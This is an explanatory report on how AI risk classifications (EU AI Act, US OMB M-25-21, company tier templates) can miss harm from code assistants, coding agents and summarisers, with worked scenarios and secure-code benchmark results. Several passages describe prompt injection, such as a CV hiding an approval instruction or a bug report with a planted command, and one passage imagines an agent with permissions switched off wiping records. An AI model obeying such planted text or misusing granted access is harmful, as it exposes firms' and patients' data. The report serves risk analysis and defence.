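# Whether low-risk classifications of internal AI tools hide pathways to high-impact harm

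## What is a low-risk internal AI tool, and how could one cause serious harm?

An internal AI tool is an AI system that an organisation's own staff use for their work, rather than one it offers to the public. Common examples help programmers write code or help other staff handle email, files and meetings. Governments and companies mostly manage AI through risk classification, which sorts systems into classes that determine how much checking each system must pass. Classification usually starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider says it built the system. Finishing a programmer's line of code is among the least harmful purposes software can have, so tools that do this tend to land in the lightest class.

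*Risk Tiering*, an AI Council Toolkit template for company committees that approve AI, reserves its lowest tier for tools that only staff use, that leave the final decision to a human, that handle no personal or sensitive data, and whose errors have minor consequences. Its examples include code completion and internal document search. A companion page, *Governing Generative AI*, puts document summarisation in the lowest tier or the one above, depending on what the documents contain. The template has no named author and doesn't show how many firms classify tools this way. Its criteria are reasonable for the factors they cover, but they can miss how much data a tool can read and what actions it can take, both of which may be extensive even when the tool's purpose is modest. They can also miss what happens to the output after the tool produces it.

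### Three tools on one working day

In this example, a developer works at a fictional firm that sells booking software to 300 dental clinics. Her tools behave as real products do.

A code assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes program code. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, for example, offer to complete code as a programmer types. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* lists what the tool collects: the code before and after the cursor, the file's name and type, and information about neighbouring open tabs. A language model then returns the rest of the line, a new block, or an edit or deletion elsewhere. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature, nothing in the file changes until the programmer accepts the suggestion. The feature does not run commands or publish anything. It affects the world only through code that a person has chosen to keep, so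 GitHub tells users to review and test that code, especially in security-sensitive software.

Before lunch she gives a coding agent the whole job of updating an old component. A coding agent is a code assistant that can also read files, run commands and change a project by itself. How much it can change depends on where it runs and what she has allowed. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes two arrangements. The cloud agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, can write only to a side branch of one project, and then requests human review of the result. The command-line agent runs on her own computer, where it can create, edit and delete files. By default it stays in the folder where she started it and needs her permission before changing a file or running a command that may be dangerous. She can turn off these permission requests, and GitHub notes that people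 who want the agent to finish a job alone will typically grant it full permissions. The card also warns that the agent may propose commands that delete files or format a hard drive.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar range. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that in manual mode the agent starts with read-only permission and asks before it edits. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews its actions in place of the user. The mode a session starts in depends partly on the user's plan and on the settings that the user and the organisation have chosen. Anthropic adds that the agent has only the permissions its user grants. This is true, but it means the risk depends partly on what people grant when they are busy. The agent's purpose is writing code in every mode, so a classification based only on purpose would be the same whether or not the agent had to ask the user first.

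In the afternoon she catches up on a meeting she missed, using a document summariser, an AI tool that condenses emails, files and meetings or answers questions about them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a widely known example. According to Microsoft, it produces text by drawing on her emails, her chats, the meeting she is in and any document she has permission to view. It changes little by itself, since Microsoft requires a person to start or approve any action that alters or sends content, such as sending an email.

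Microsoft's main assurance on that point is that the summariser can open only what the user could already open. This does limit the tool, but less than it seems to. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (2026), by Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on interviews with 62 data and technology executives, one of whom remarked that users sometimes have access to more than they realise. The briefing gives the case of a manager who asks for salary benchmarks and gets the executives' pay. The file permissions had been wrong all along, but nobody noticed until they had a good search tool.

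### Flaws, keys and planted instructions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could exploit to do harm. The *vulnerability* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen official definitions, most of which have roughly this meaning. Two public catalogues track these flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as a program failing to check whether a user may see a record. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in real products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to CVE Program's *About CVE*. If somebody found that missing check in one version of a booking program and published it, the flaw would be a CVE record.

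The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, which maintains CWE, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A test that finds a CWE weakness in AI-written code has therefore found something that might matter, but much else must happen before anyone is harmed. CVE records, by contrast, understate the problem because they omit flaws in firms' private code that nobody discloses.

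A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that someone may use it. Most systems cannot tell who is presenting a valid credential, so a program or thief that holds one can do whatever the credential's owner can. For this reason, GitHub's cloud agent receives only the credentials that somebody has deliberately placed in its environment, and GitHub's checks on the agent's work include a scan for keys and tokens.

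An organisation's software supply chain is the outside packages, tools and services it uses to build its software. Wikipedia's *Software supply chain* compares the inventory of these parts to the list of ingredients on a food package. The dental firm is in the middle of such a chain. It builds its software with other people's packages and an outside code assistant, and 300 clinics depend on what it ships.

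Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads that the AI wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model processes both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit what the system can do if an injection succeeds. If a model can operate other tools, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

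Microsoft sets the boundary for a document summariser at the user's own permissions, so an attacker who plants an instruction can reach only what that user can reach. That may be very little if the user is a receptionist, or most of the company's data if the user is a finance director.

### How far the harm reaches

"Serious harm" needs a fixed meaning, or every lost afternoon will qualify. What separates the cases best is how far the damage travels.

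- Contained harm stays within one team. An agent deletes a day's work, or a reviewer catches a dangerous flaw before release and the team spends a week on repairs.
- Organisation-level harm damages one organisation as a whole: it loses money, trade secrets, a working service or the confidentiality of its staff's records.
- Spreading harm reaches many organisations or the public, usually because they run the organisation's software or because it holds their data.

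Harm is high-impact, or serious, if it reaches the organisation level or above. (The US federal government uses "high-impact AI" differently, to mean AI that serves as a principal basis for significant decisions.) There is no sharp line between the upper two levels, organisation-level and spreading harm. A leak of a dozen customers' details is best counted as organisation-level, since the firm can phone all of them, while a leak of a million customers' details is clearly spreading harm.

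Computer security has an older scale that measures how severe harm is rather than how widely it spreads. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199, rates the possible effect of a failure as low, moderate or high, with separate ratings for confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability (whether it is there when needed). Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003) summarises low as a limited effect on an agency's mission, finances or individuals, moderate as a serious effect, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. Severe harm doesn't have to be widespread. If a company goes bankrupt after losing its designs, the harm is catastrophic at the organisation level, while a leak of ten million email addresses affects far more people but brings most of them only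 some junk mail.

FIPS 199 differs from AI classification, which starts with what a system is for. Under FIPS 199, agencies rate a system by the worst harm that could follow from a breach of the information in it, using the highest rating that applies. The system's purpose affects the rating only indirectly, through the information the system needs.

### From a small task to a breach

At the dental firm, the developer is given the small task of adding a button that lets a clinic download its own patient list. The code assistant suggests twenty lines that work, and she accepts them. However, the code doesn't check that the person requesting a list belongs to that clinic. The colleague who reviews the change is focused on the file format, and the automatic tests only cover clinics requesting their own lists, so neither catches the problem. The update goes out to 300 clinics. Four months later,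 someone with an ordinary login at one clinic notices the gap and downloads the patient records of all the others.

This is spreading harm, and its route was a flaw in the tool's output. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it never accessed a patient record. If the firm had filled in the template's form for it, every answer would have been correct: only staff use it, a human decides, and it sees no sensitive data. The damage occurred in a different system, which was full of sensitive data and which the form did not cover.

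The same task could have caused harm by disclosing a password. Suppose the twenty lines of code had no vulnerability, but the developer had first asked the document summariser how the patient database works. Its answer included a password that a colleague had once left in a chat, and she pasted the answer into the task's notes, where outside contractors could read it.

The harm could also have come through the tool's access. She could have given the whole task to the coding agent, running on her own machine with permission requests turned off and access to a live database credential. The agent could then have misjudged the job and wiped the records, or followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in a bug report. In this scheme, prompt injection is one way for an attacker to cause a disclosure or a misuse of access, rather than a separate route to harm. Disclosure and misuse of access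 can also happen by accident.

Specialists categorize these risks in much the same way. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new ranking of risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first and "sensitive information disclosure" second. "Excessive agency", which covers damaging actions by a system with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth to third. Flawed code fits the list less neatly, and the closest entry is "misinformation", meaning wrong output that looks credible enough for a person or another system to act on.

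### The claim, stated exactly

This report tests the claim that an organisation can correctly class an internal AI tool as low-risk for its purpose, and the tool can still be one step in a series of events that ends in serious harm.

The word "correctly" excludes plain mistakes. If a committee breaches its own criteria by approving a summariser that reads medical files, the failure is the committee's. The code assistant in the example meets every condition of the lowest tier. The coding agent with its questions switched off arguably does not, because the template's criteria include the degree of automation and a human making the final decision. Such an agent could fairly be called misclassified from the start, but its low-risk classification may have been right when it was made and then left unchanged as the agent's access grew. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe this "autonomy creep",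 in which organisations keep giving agents new tasks without revisiting who oversees them, and permissions granted for one job are reused in combinations that nobody evaluated.

"One link" means that the tool contributed to the harm, but other things had to fail as well. MITRE's catalogue uses the term "composite" for two or more weaknesses that are dangerous only together, so that removing any one of them removes most of the risk. The breach at the dental firm happened only because the missing check, the distracted reviewer and the narrow tests coincided. A tired human could have written the same twenty lines, so the tool counts as a link only if it made the harm more likely or larger than it would have been with the work done by hand.

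Stated this way, the claim is modest, and one well-documented case would establish it. It may even seem trivial, since the same is true of email and spreadsheets, but the "low-risk" label makes it interesting. If a low-risk classification means that nobody checks the place where the harm enters, and ordinary security reviews don't catch it either, then the classification hides a pathway to harm. If other reviews do catch it, the classification is merely incomplete, which may be acceptable.

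A single case, however severe, cannot show the much stronger claim that tools of this kind are usually dangerous. That would require data on how many organisations use such tools, how often harm follows, and how that compares with the same work done without AI. Expert concern is a poor substitute for such data. OWASP's practitioners have ranked prompt injection first three times in a row, but OWASP says prompt injection would not make the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may well be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if practitioners were overrating the threat.

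## How do governments and companies decide that a tool is low-risk?

Whether a low-risk classification hides a path to serious harm depends on the questions used to assign it. Three sets of rules matter most for internal AI tools: the European Union's AI Act, which binds those who supply or use AI in the EU; a White House memorandum, which binds US federal agencies; and the tier schemes that companies write for themselves. All three start with the job the tool does, but the questions that follow differ.

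### The EU's closed list

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, draws the classes as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems, then systems with transparency duties, and finally systems with minimal or no risk. The briefing labels this bottom class "not regulated", which is almost accurate, but organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use.

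The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, those requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, lack of transparency and vulnerability to attack by third parties. A tool below the high-risk class doesn't have to meet the Act's security requirements for AI systems, though other laws on data protection and product security still apply to it.

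Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity check. A code assistant is neither, so this route doesn't cover it. The second route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

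Under Annex III, a system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if it is put to a use that the annex names within that area. Paragraph 65 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026 to set out how the Commission reads Article 6, treats the list of uses as exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. For example, recruiting people is a named use within the area of employment. Formatting the personnel department's newsletter is not a named use, even though a tool that does so also works in that area.

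A system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list. The provider (broadly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) sets out that purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III (paragraph 70). If the intended purpose includes no listed use, the system cannot be high-risk by this route (paragraph 77).

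A general code assistant normally falls outside Annex III because its purpose, writing code, is not a listed use. This classification does not depend on how much of a company's code the assistant can read or what that code controls.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising that a human will check the output. The European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so an AI that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list even if a recruiter reads every ranking. The Act is stricter on this point than many company schemes, which treat a human decision-maker as a reason for a lighter tier.

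There are good reasons to use a closed list. Providers can see in advance which rules apply, and most systems avoid the paperwork. A test that covered anything that could conceivably contribute to a disaster would make even spreadsheets high-risk. The Act also requires the provider to assess its system before putting it on the market. At that point, the provider knows what it built the system for and can answer for that purpose, but it cannot know which folders and passwords each customer will later hand over. Access is mostly up to the customer, and for a system outside Annex III, the classification process doesn't include asking the customer about it.

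### Tools sold for everything

The word "normally" is needed because of paragraph 12 of the draft. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable, and the system would be high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the sales material promoted it.

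This is a bigger problem for document summarisers than for code assistants. A provider that sells an assistant for "any document, any team", and shows it comparing job applicants in a demonstration video, has a weak case for staying out of the class, while a provider that consistently sells its product as a tool for writing software has a much stronger one. A coding agent is somewhere in between, because it can read files and run commands, which makes it useful for many tasks besides programming, and its provider may advertise those uses.

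*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports business groups' complaint that this part of the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. They may be right, but the draft could also be too narrow, because a tool's classification can depend on how it is advertised. A summariser advertised in broad terms might be classified as high-risk and have to meet the security requirements, while a carefully advertised one with the same access to the same files would not. The first firm's customers would be better protected, largely because of how the firm described its product.

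The guidelines on high-risk classification also still appear to be in draft as of early December 2026, so their wording could change. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. At the end of July, Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, listed final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties but only draft ones on high-risk classification. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from it.

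### An exemption that code assistants do not need

A general code assistant is not covered by Annex III of the EU AI Act, so its light treatment doesn't depend on the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is on the Annex III list, for example because the system performs a "narrow procedural task". Finishing a line of code may sound like such a task, but the provider of a general code assistant has no exemption to claim, document or register.

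The exemption is still worth understanding, because it shows what the Act means by low risk. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
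- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work, cannot use the exemption.

In paragraph 88, the European Commission states that a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of harm, and that it may qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". But the Commission tells providers to read the conditions narrowly and to remember that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

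In the Commission's example from border control, an AI system scans every visa file that applicants submit, converts the documents into text, files them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. This system could be exempt, provided that it doesn't rank or hide documents, label them as more or less useful, or suggest what the officer should do next. This is sensible as a judgement about the system's effect on decisions, since putting a passport scan in the passport folder is unlikely to get anyone refused a visa. But the system also reads every applicant's passport. If it leaked data or someone took control of it, the number of people harmed would depend on how many files it could open, and the exemption doesn't take that number into account.

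Under paragraph 115, the provider's assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, which condition applies, and why it does not profile people. This list also leaves out what data the system can read, what it can change and which credentials it holds.

The provider must also register an exempted system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the European Union kept it in the Omnibus, describing registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Omnibus shortened the form, however, removing among other things the summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The provider must still write the full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. Outsiders can see in the database that a system is exempt and under which condition, but they see less of the reasoning.

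The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, even to an AI that ranks job applicants. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the same reason, it moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. For now, classifying internal tools is mainly useful for planning.

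### Agents and safety components

Two parts of the draft look as if they might catch a powerful coding agent after all.

A provider could try to avoid the rules by splitting an applicant-ranking system into five harmless-looking modules, each with its own small task. Under paragraph 75, the European Commission would still assess the combination as a single system, including where AI agents coordinate through linked actions. Under paragraph 90, a module that would qualify for the exemption alone loses it when it is part of such a system.

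This is a real safeguard, and it shows that the Commission has thought about agents. But it applies only when the linked parts together serve a use on the Annex III list, regardless of what they have the power to do. An agent that reads a bug report, edits a program, runs the tests and publishes the result performs many linked actions, but their combined purpose is still to fix a bug, which isn't on the list. Paragraph 90 doesn't change this even on its broadest reading, in which no part of an agentic system could ever be exempt, because an agent outside the list doesn't need an exemption.

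The other candidate is critical infrastructure. Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A coding agent at a power company sounds like the sort of thing this should cover. The European Commission reads "safety component" to mean something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and several groups of tools fall outside:

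- Paragraph 181 excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise.
- Paragraph 185 excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, or damage caused by third parties.
- Paragraph 187 excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, such as one that detects unauthorised access or identifies stolen data.

Paragraph 185 is about components whose only job is to prevent damage by outsiders, and it does not state that such damage is unimportant. But the combined effect is that this part of the Act deals with physical infrastructure, machinery and people's bodily safety. An AI system that guards a power company's network against intruders is not a safety component, and one that helps write the network's software is even further from being one.

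In the Commission's examples from cloud computing, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a provider's data centre is high-risk because it protects the building and the people in it. AI systems that manage the provider's trouble tickets or answer technicians' questions from a maintenance guide are not high-risk. If the ticket system also held a credential for the customers' servers, its misuse could harm thousands of organisations without causing physical damage. It would still be a supportive tool under paragraph 181, whereas that harm would count under FIPS 199.

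An internal AI tool might still count as a safety component under the amended definition that the European Union adopted in July 2026, two months after the draft guidelines came out. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger people or property. The second condition depends on consequences, so it could perhaps cover an agent that an operator had built permanently into the controls of a water plant. It would not cover a general code assistant on a programmer's laptop, because the assistant is not a component of the plant. The legislators also write in the recitals, which explain the law's aims, that user assistance, automation and convenience are not safety functions. The final guidelines will have to clarify how the two conditions relate.

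### The US test: what rests on the output

The US federal government regulates its own use of AI through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, counts AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has legal or other significant consequences for any of these interests:

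- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

An agency that uses high-impact AI must, among other things, test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it once it is in use and keep it under human oversight. These requirements do not apply to other AI.

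This test is more flexible than the EU's. It has no closed list of uses, so an agency has to consider the consequences of the tool's output. It also covers a broader list of interests. The last item includes sensitive information, which a document summariser might accidentally disclose.

The difficulty is in the words "output" and "principal basis". A summariser at a defence agency might show a classified paragraph to someone who shouldn't see it. The leak damages an interest on the list, but it came from the tool's access to the paragraph, and nobody based a decision on the summary. A code assistant might complete a line in the program that pays disability benefits. If the line is wrong, thousands of people may not get their money. It would be hard to call the suggestion a principal basis for refusing them, though, because a programmer accepted it, a reviewer approved it and Congress set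 the eligibility rules. On a natural reading neither tool is high-impact, even though both can harm something that OMB set out to protect.

A coding agent is harder to classify. The test covers actions as well as decisions, and an agent that changes live benefit records is acting on its own output. A cautious agency could reasonably class it as high-impact, but the memorandum's wording also allows a less cautious agency to argue that the agent's job is to maintain software and that this affects nobody's rights.

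In its guidance for the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, OMB expects that everyday tools will generally not be high-impact. It lets agencies report certain common uses in bulk, including code generation, report summarisation and security controls, unless a particular use is high-impact. This avoids many repetitive entries, but it also removes the detail that would distinguish a code assistant limited to one harmless project from one that can read an agency's entire code base.

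The inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies marked 445, or about 12%, as high-impact. That share reflects how agencies applied a test about decisions, so it doesn't establish whether the other 88% are harmless or dangerous. Because of bulk reporting, the figure isn't a count of tools either. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that agencies had relabelled some uses. A label can change even if the tool hasn't, because an agency may have corrected a mistake, applied a new definition or judged the use less strictly.

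The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, classed a clinical summariser as high-impact. If a summary of a patient's history leaves out an allergy, a doctor who relies on it may prescribe the wrong drug. The test works well here because it separates this tool from low-risk summarisers by what people do with the output. But it would not separate an office email summariser that can open one mailbox from one that can open every mailbox in the department.

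### How companies sort requests

Company staff constantly ask for new AI tools, and a committee that fully reviews every request soon has a backlog of several months. Companies therefore usually ask a few quick questions to sort requests into tiers. Some requests take a fast route with standard conditions and little discussion, while others go to a slower review by specialists in law, security and privacy.

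Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, gives summarising meetings as an example of a request that fits the fast route, and estimates that at least 75% of requests could go that way. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company gets 400 requests a year, a full review takes 20 hours and a fast one takes an hour. Reviewing every request in full would take 8,000 hours. Sending 300 down the fast route would cut this to 2,300 hours and leave reviewers less tired when they assess the 100 serious requests, which could easily make the company safer overall.

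This approach relies heavily on the quick questions, because they may be the only ones the AI committee asks about three in four requests. The AI Council Toolkit's template is a fairly typical example, with four questions about users, human decisions, data and errors.

Asking whether a tool handles sensitive data is an improvement on Annex III, where the answer would make no difference. But "handles" is ambiguous, because it could mean the data a tool normally processes or all the data it can access. A meeting summariser normally processes the meetings it is asked to summarise. If it can also search every recording and chat the user can open, it has access to far more. An honest employee could describe only the tool's normal use on the form and leave out this wider access, particularly since the employee filling in the form is usually the one who wants the tool.

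BCG's figure is an estimate of what companies could do, and it doesn't measure how often a security specialist still reviews a fast-route request. Some firms surely ask about access at the first step.

### One code assistant at a bank

A fictional bank in Vienna wants a code assistant for its 400 programmers. They will use it on the payments system, the mobile app and an AI system that scores loan applicants. The assistant suggests code, and a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

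Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the assistant, and that classification carries over to the bank. The bank's loan-scoring system is high-risk because Annex III lists evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. It would not be high-risk if it scored only companies on their business accounts. The assistant's purpose is to write code, including code for the scoring system, and it plays no part when the finished system scores an applicant, so the rule on combined systems should not apply. The critical infrastructure entry doesn't cover banking either. The assistant is therefore outside Annex III, and the provider doesn't need the exemption. That would change only if the bank started using the assistant itself to judge applicants, in which case the bank would take on a provider's obligations for a high-risk system.

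Once they apply, the AI Act's accuracy and security requirements for the loan-scoring system should provide a check on any flaw the assistant introduces there. The payments system moves far more money, but it contains no AI in this example, so the Act sets no requirements for it. Any check on flaws there would have to come from ordinary security rules.

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not banks, so the example for the American test is a hypothetical US government lender with the same assistant and the same three projects. Credit is one of the protected interests, but loan officers base their decisions on the scoring system, not on the assistant's suggestions. The lender would probably have to class the scoring system as high-impact. The assistant is not high-impact, and the lender can report it in bulk as code generation.

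The bank's committee uses the toolkit's four questions. Only staff will use the assistant, and a programmer will accept or reject every suggestion. The team writes that the tool handles no customer data, because customer records are kept in a database and not in the code. The committee spends longer on whether the consequences of an error would be minor, because a mistake in payments code could be very expensive, but somebody points out that reviewers and tests will check the code first. The committee gives the tool the lowest tier and the fast route. A stricter committee might reasonably have withheld the lowest tier because of that last question.

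The table sets out which questions each scheme put to the assistant on the way to these answers.

| Question about the code assistant | AI Act, Annex III | M-25-21 | Company template |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Yes, and this decides the class | Yes, through the decisions that rest on its output | Yes |
| Does a person make the final decision? | No, it makes no difference to the list | Partly, through "principal basis" | Yes |
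| Does its normal work involve sensitive data? | No | Only if decisions based on its output affect privacy or protected information | Yes |
| What else could it read? | No | No | No |
| Which credentials are within its reach? | No | No | No |
| Can outsiders put text in front of it? | No | No | No |
| Which systems will run the code it writes? | No | Only if the code counts as a principal basis for a decision or action | Partly, through "minor consequences" |

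At this bank, the answers to the unasked questions are worrying. The assistant can read files near the one on the screen. One is a settings file in which a programmer left a working password for the payments database three years ago. Another contains test data copied from real customers, so the team's answer about customer data was an honest mistake. The code also includes packages from outside the bank, with comments written by people the bank doesn't know. Harm won't necessarily follow, but the assistant could be honestly classified three times without anyone opening the settings file.

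Six months later the provider adds an agent to the product, and the bank switches it on. The agent can search the whole project, run commands and, with that old password, change payment records. Its purpose is still to write code, so its status under Annex III doesn't change. The American lender could argue either way about whether the agent's actions make it high-impact. The classification under the company template would probably change, because a human no longer decides on every step. But somebody would have to fill in the form again, and they might not, because the agent arrived as an update to a tool the committee had already approved.

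## How often do AI models write insecure code in controlled tests?

The committee at the Vienna bank put its code assistant in the lowest tier partly because reviewers and tests would check the payments code. The more often the assistant writes vulnerable code, the more those checks have to catch. Since 2021, researchers and security companies have measured how often AI models write such code by giving them programming tasks and inspecting the results. In tests from 2026, scores for secure code range from about 16% to 84%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what the testers counted as a success.

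### How a test works

A tester gives the model a task, such as writing the part of a web application that stores and returns users' files. The description covers what the program must do but usually doesn't mention security, because developers often don't mention it either.

The tester then runs the program on ordinary requests to see whether it works. These functional tests can be wrong. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports two faulty tests and two ambiguous task descriptions in an earlier benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). Functional tests are also poor at finding vulnerabilities, because ordinary requests seldom trigger them. The dental firm's tests passed because they covered only clinics that asked for their own patient lists.

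Finding known flaws therefore takes a separate check, such as a scanner, which searches the code without running it for patterns that its makers associate with particular CWE flaw types. Scanners are quick, but they may flag a line as dangerous when another part of the program has already made the input safe. They can also miss flaws that leave no recognisable pattern, such as a program's failure to check which clinic is asking for a list. Von Arx and colleagues add that a scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the programming language and the framework (the ready-made base on which the program is built).

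The alternative is a test attack, in which the tester runs the program in isolation, tries a known kind of misuse and looks for a visible result, such as the program returning a file it should have protected. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but a failed one proves much less because the program may be vulnerable to something the tester didn't try. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

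The true figure can be well below that ceiling. Von Arx and colleagues used a language model to write new test attacks for the earlier benchmark, then ran the old and new attacks on the same AI-written programs. The new attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as the old ones did, but missed 164 that the old ones had flagged, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

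Test attacks can also be unfair. Von Arx and colleagues audited 71 of their attacks by hand and found only one unsound. But their main results exclude attacks that try to exhaust a server's resources, because these often penalised programs over limits that the task had never specified.

### Working code and secure code

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 80 of them work. If 70% of the working programs are also secure, then 56 programs are working and secure, 24 work but contain a security flaw, and 20 don't work.

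A tester could truthfully report that 56% of the programs were correct and secure, that 30% of the working programs were vulnerable, or that 24% of all the programs worked but had a security flaw. Those 24 programs are the main concern because they look finished, while somebody will probably notice a program that doesn't work.

Security tests that don't also check whether the code works can give strange results, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that an empty answer would pass all of its security tests.

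*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study from the security consultancy IOActive, gave 730 everyday programming requests to 27 models and tools and used automatic detectors to score the answers only on security. StarCoder2, a small open-source model, scored 62.8%, ahead of OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4 at 59.5%. StarCoder2 may write safer code, or it may write simpler or less complete code, which gives the detectors less to find.

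### Results from 2021 to 2026

In the best-known early measurement, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot. About 40% of the security-relevant completions were vulnerable, according to a summary by Wu and colleagues. That rate covers only code in which a security mistake was possible, and much ordinary code offers no such opportunity. The result is also five years old, and the models behind code assistants have changed completely since.

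Veracode has repeated one test since then. The company sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code needs scanning, and it uses its own scanner to judge the answers. But it describes its method clearly. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) sets out 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four flaw types. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, which it can do safely or unsafely. On average, 55% of the answers were secure.

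For the summer edition, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the company tested 11 newer models. The best, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. The average across more than 100 models was 56%. (The match with the 56 programs above is a coincidence. Veracode's figure counts secure answers and doesn't require them to do the job.)

Veracode concludes that security has barely improved while the models got much better at everything else. The spring breakdown by flaw type makes this less clear:

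| Flaw type | Secure answers |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 86% |
| SQL injection (a user's text runs as a database command) | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting (one user's text runs as code in another's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (a user's text forges entries in the program's records) | 13% |

A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the last two would score 50%. As long as models keep failing on the last two, the average will stay near its present level even if they improve on the first two. Some failures on the last two may be false alarms, because a scanner checking one function often can't detect whether another part of the program cleans the text. Each flaw type has the same number of tasks, so the four rates should average 55%, but they average 49%, presumably because they cover a slightly different set of results.

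Tests that use attacks give lower figures for code that both works and is secure. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write complete web backends, the parts of web applications that handle requests on a server. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 frameworks. Von Arx and colleagues re-examined the benchmark, and the best model they tried, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote working programs in 81% of cases and programs that were also secure in 60%. On 40 new applications that they created, the model wrote working programs 83% of the time, but programs that both worked and resisted the attacks only 36% of the time.

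Small size didn't make those programs safe. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's joint score was only 36% on the easiest of the new applications, which accept a single kind of request, compared with 40% on the middle group and 25% on the hardest.

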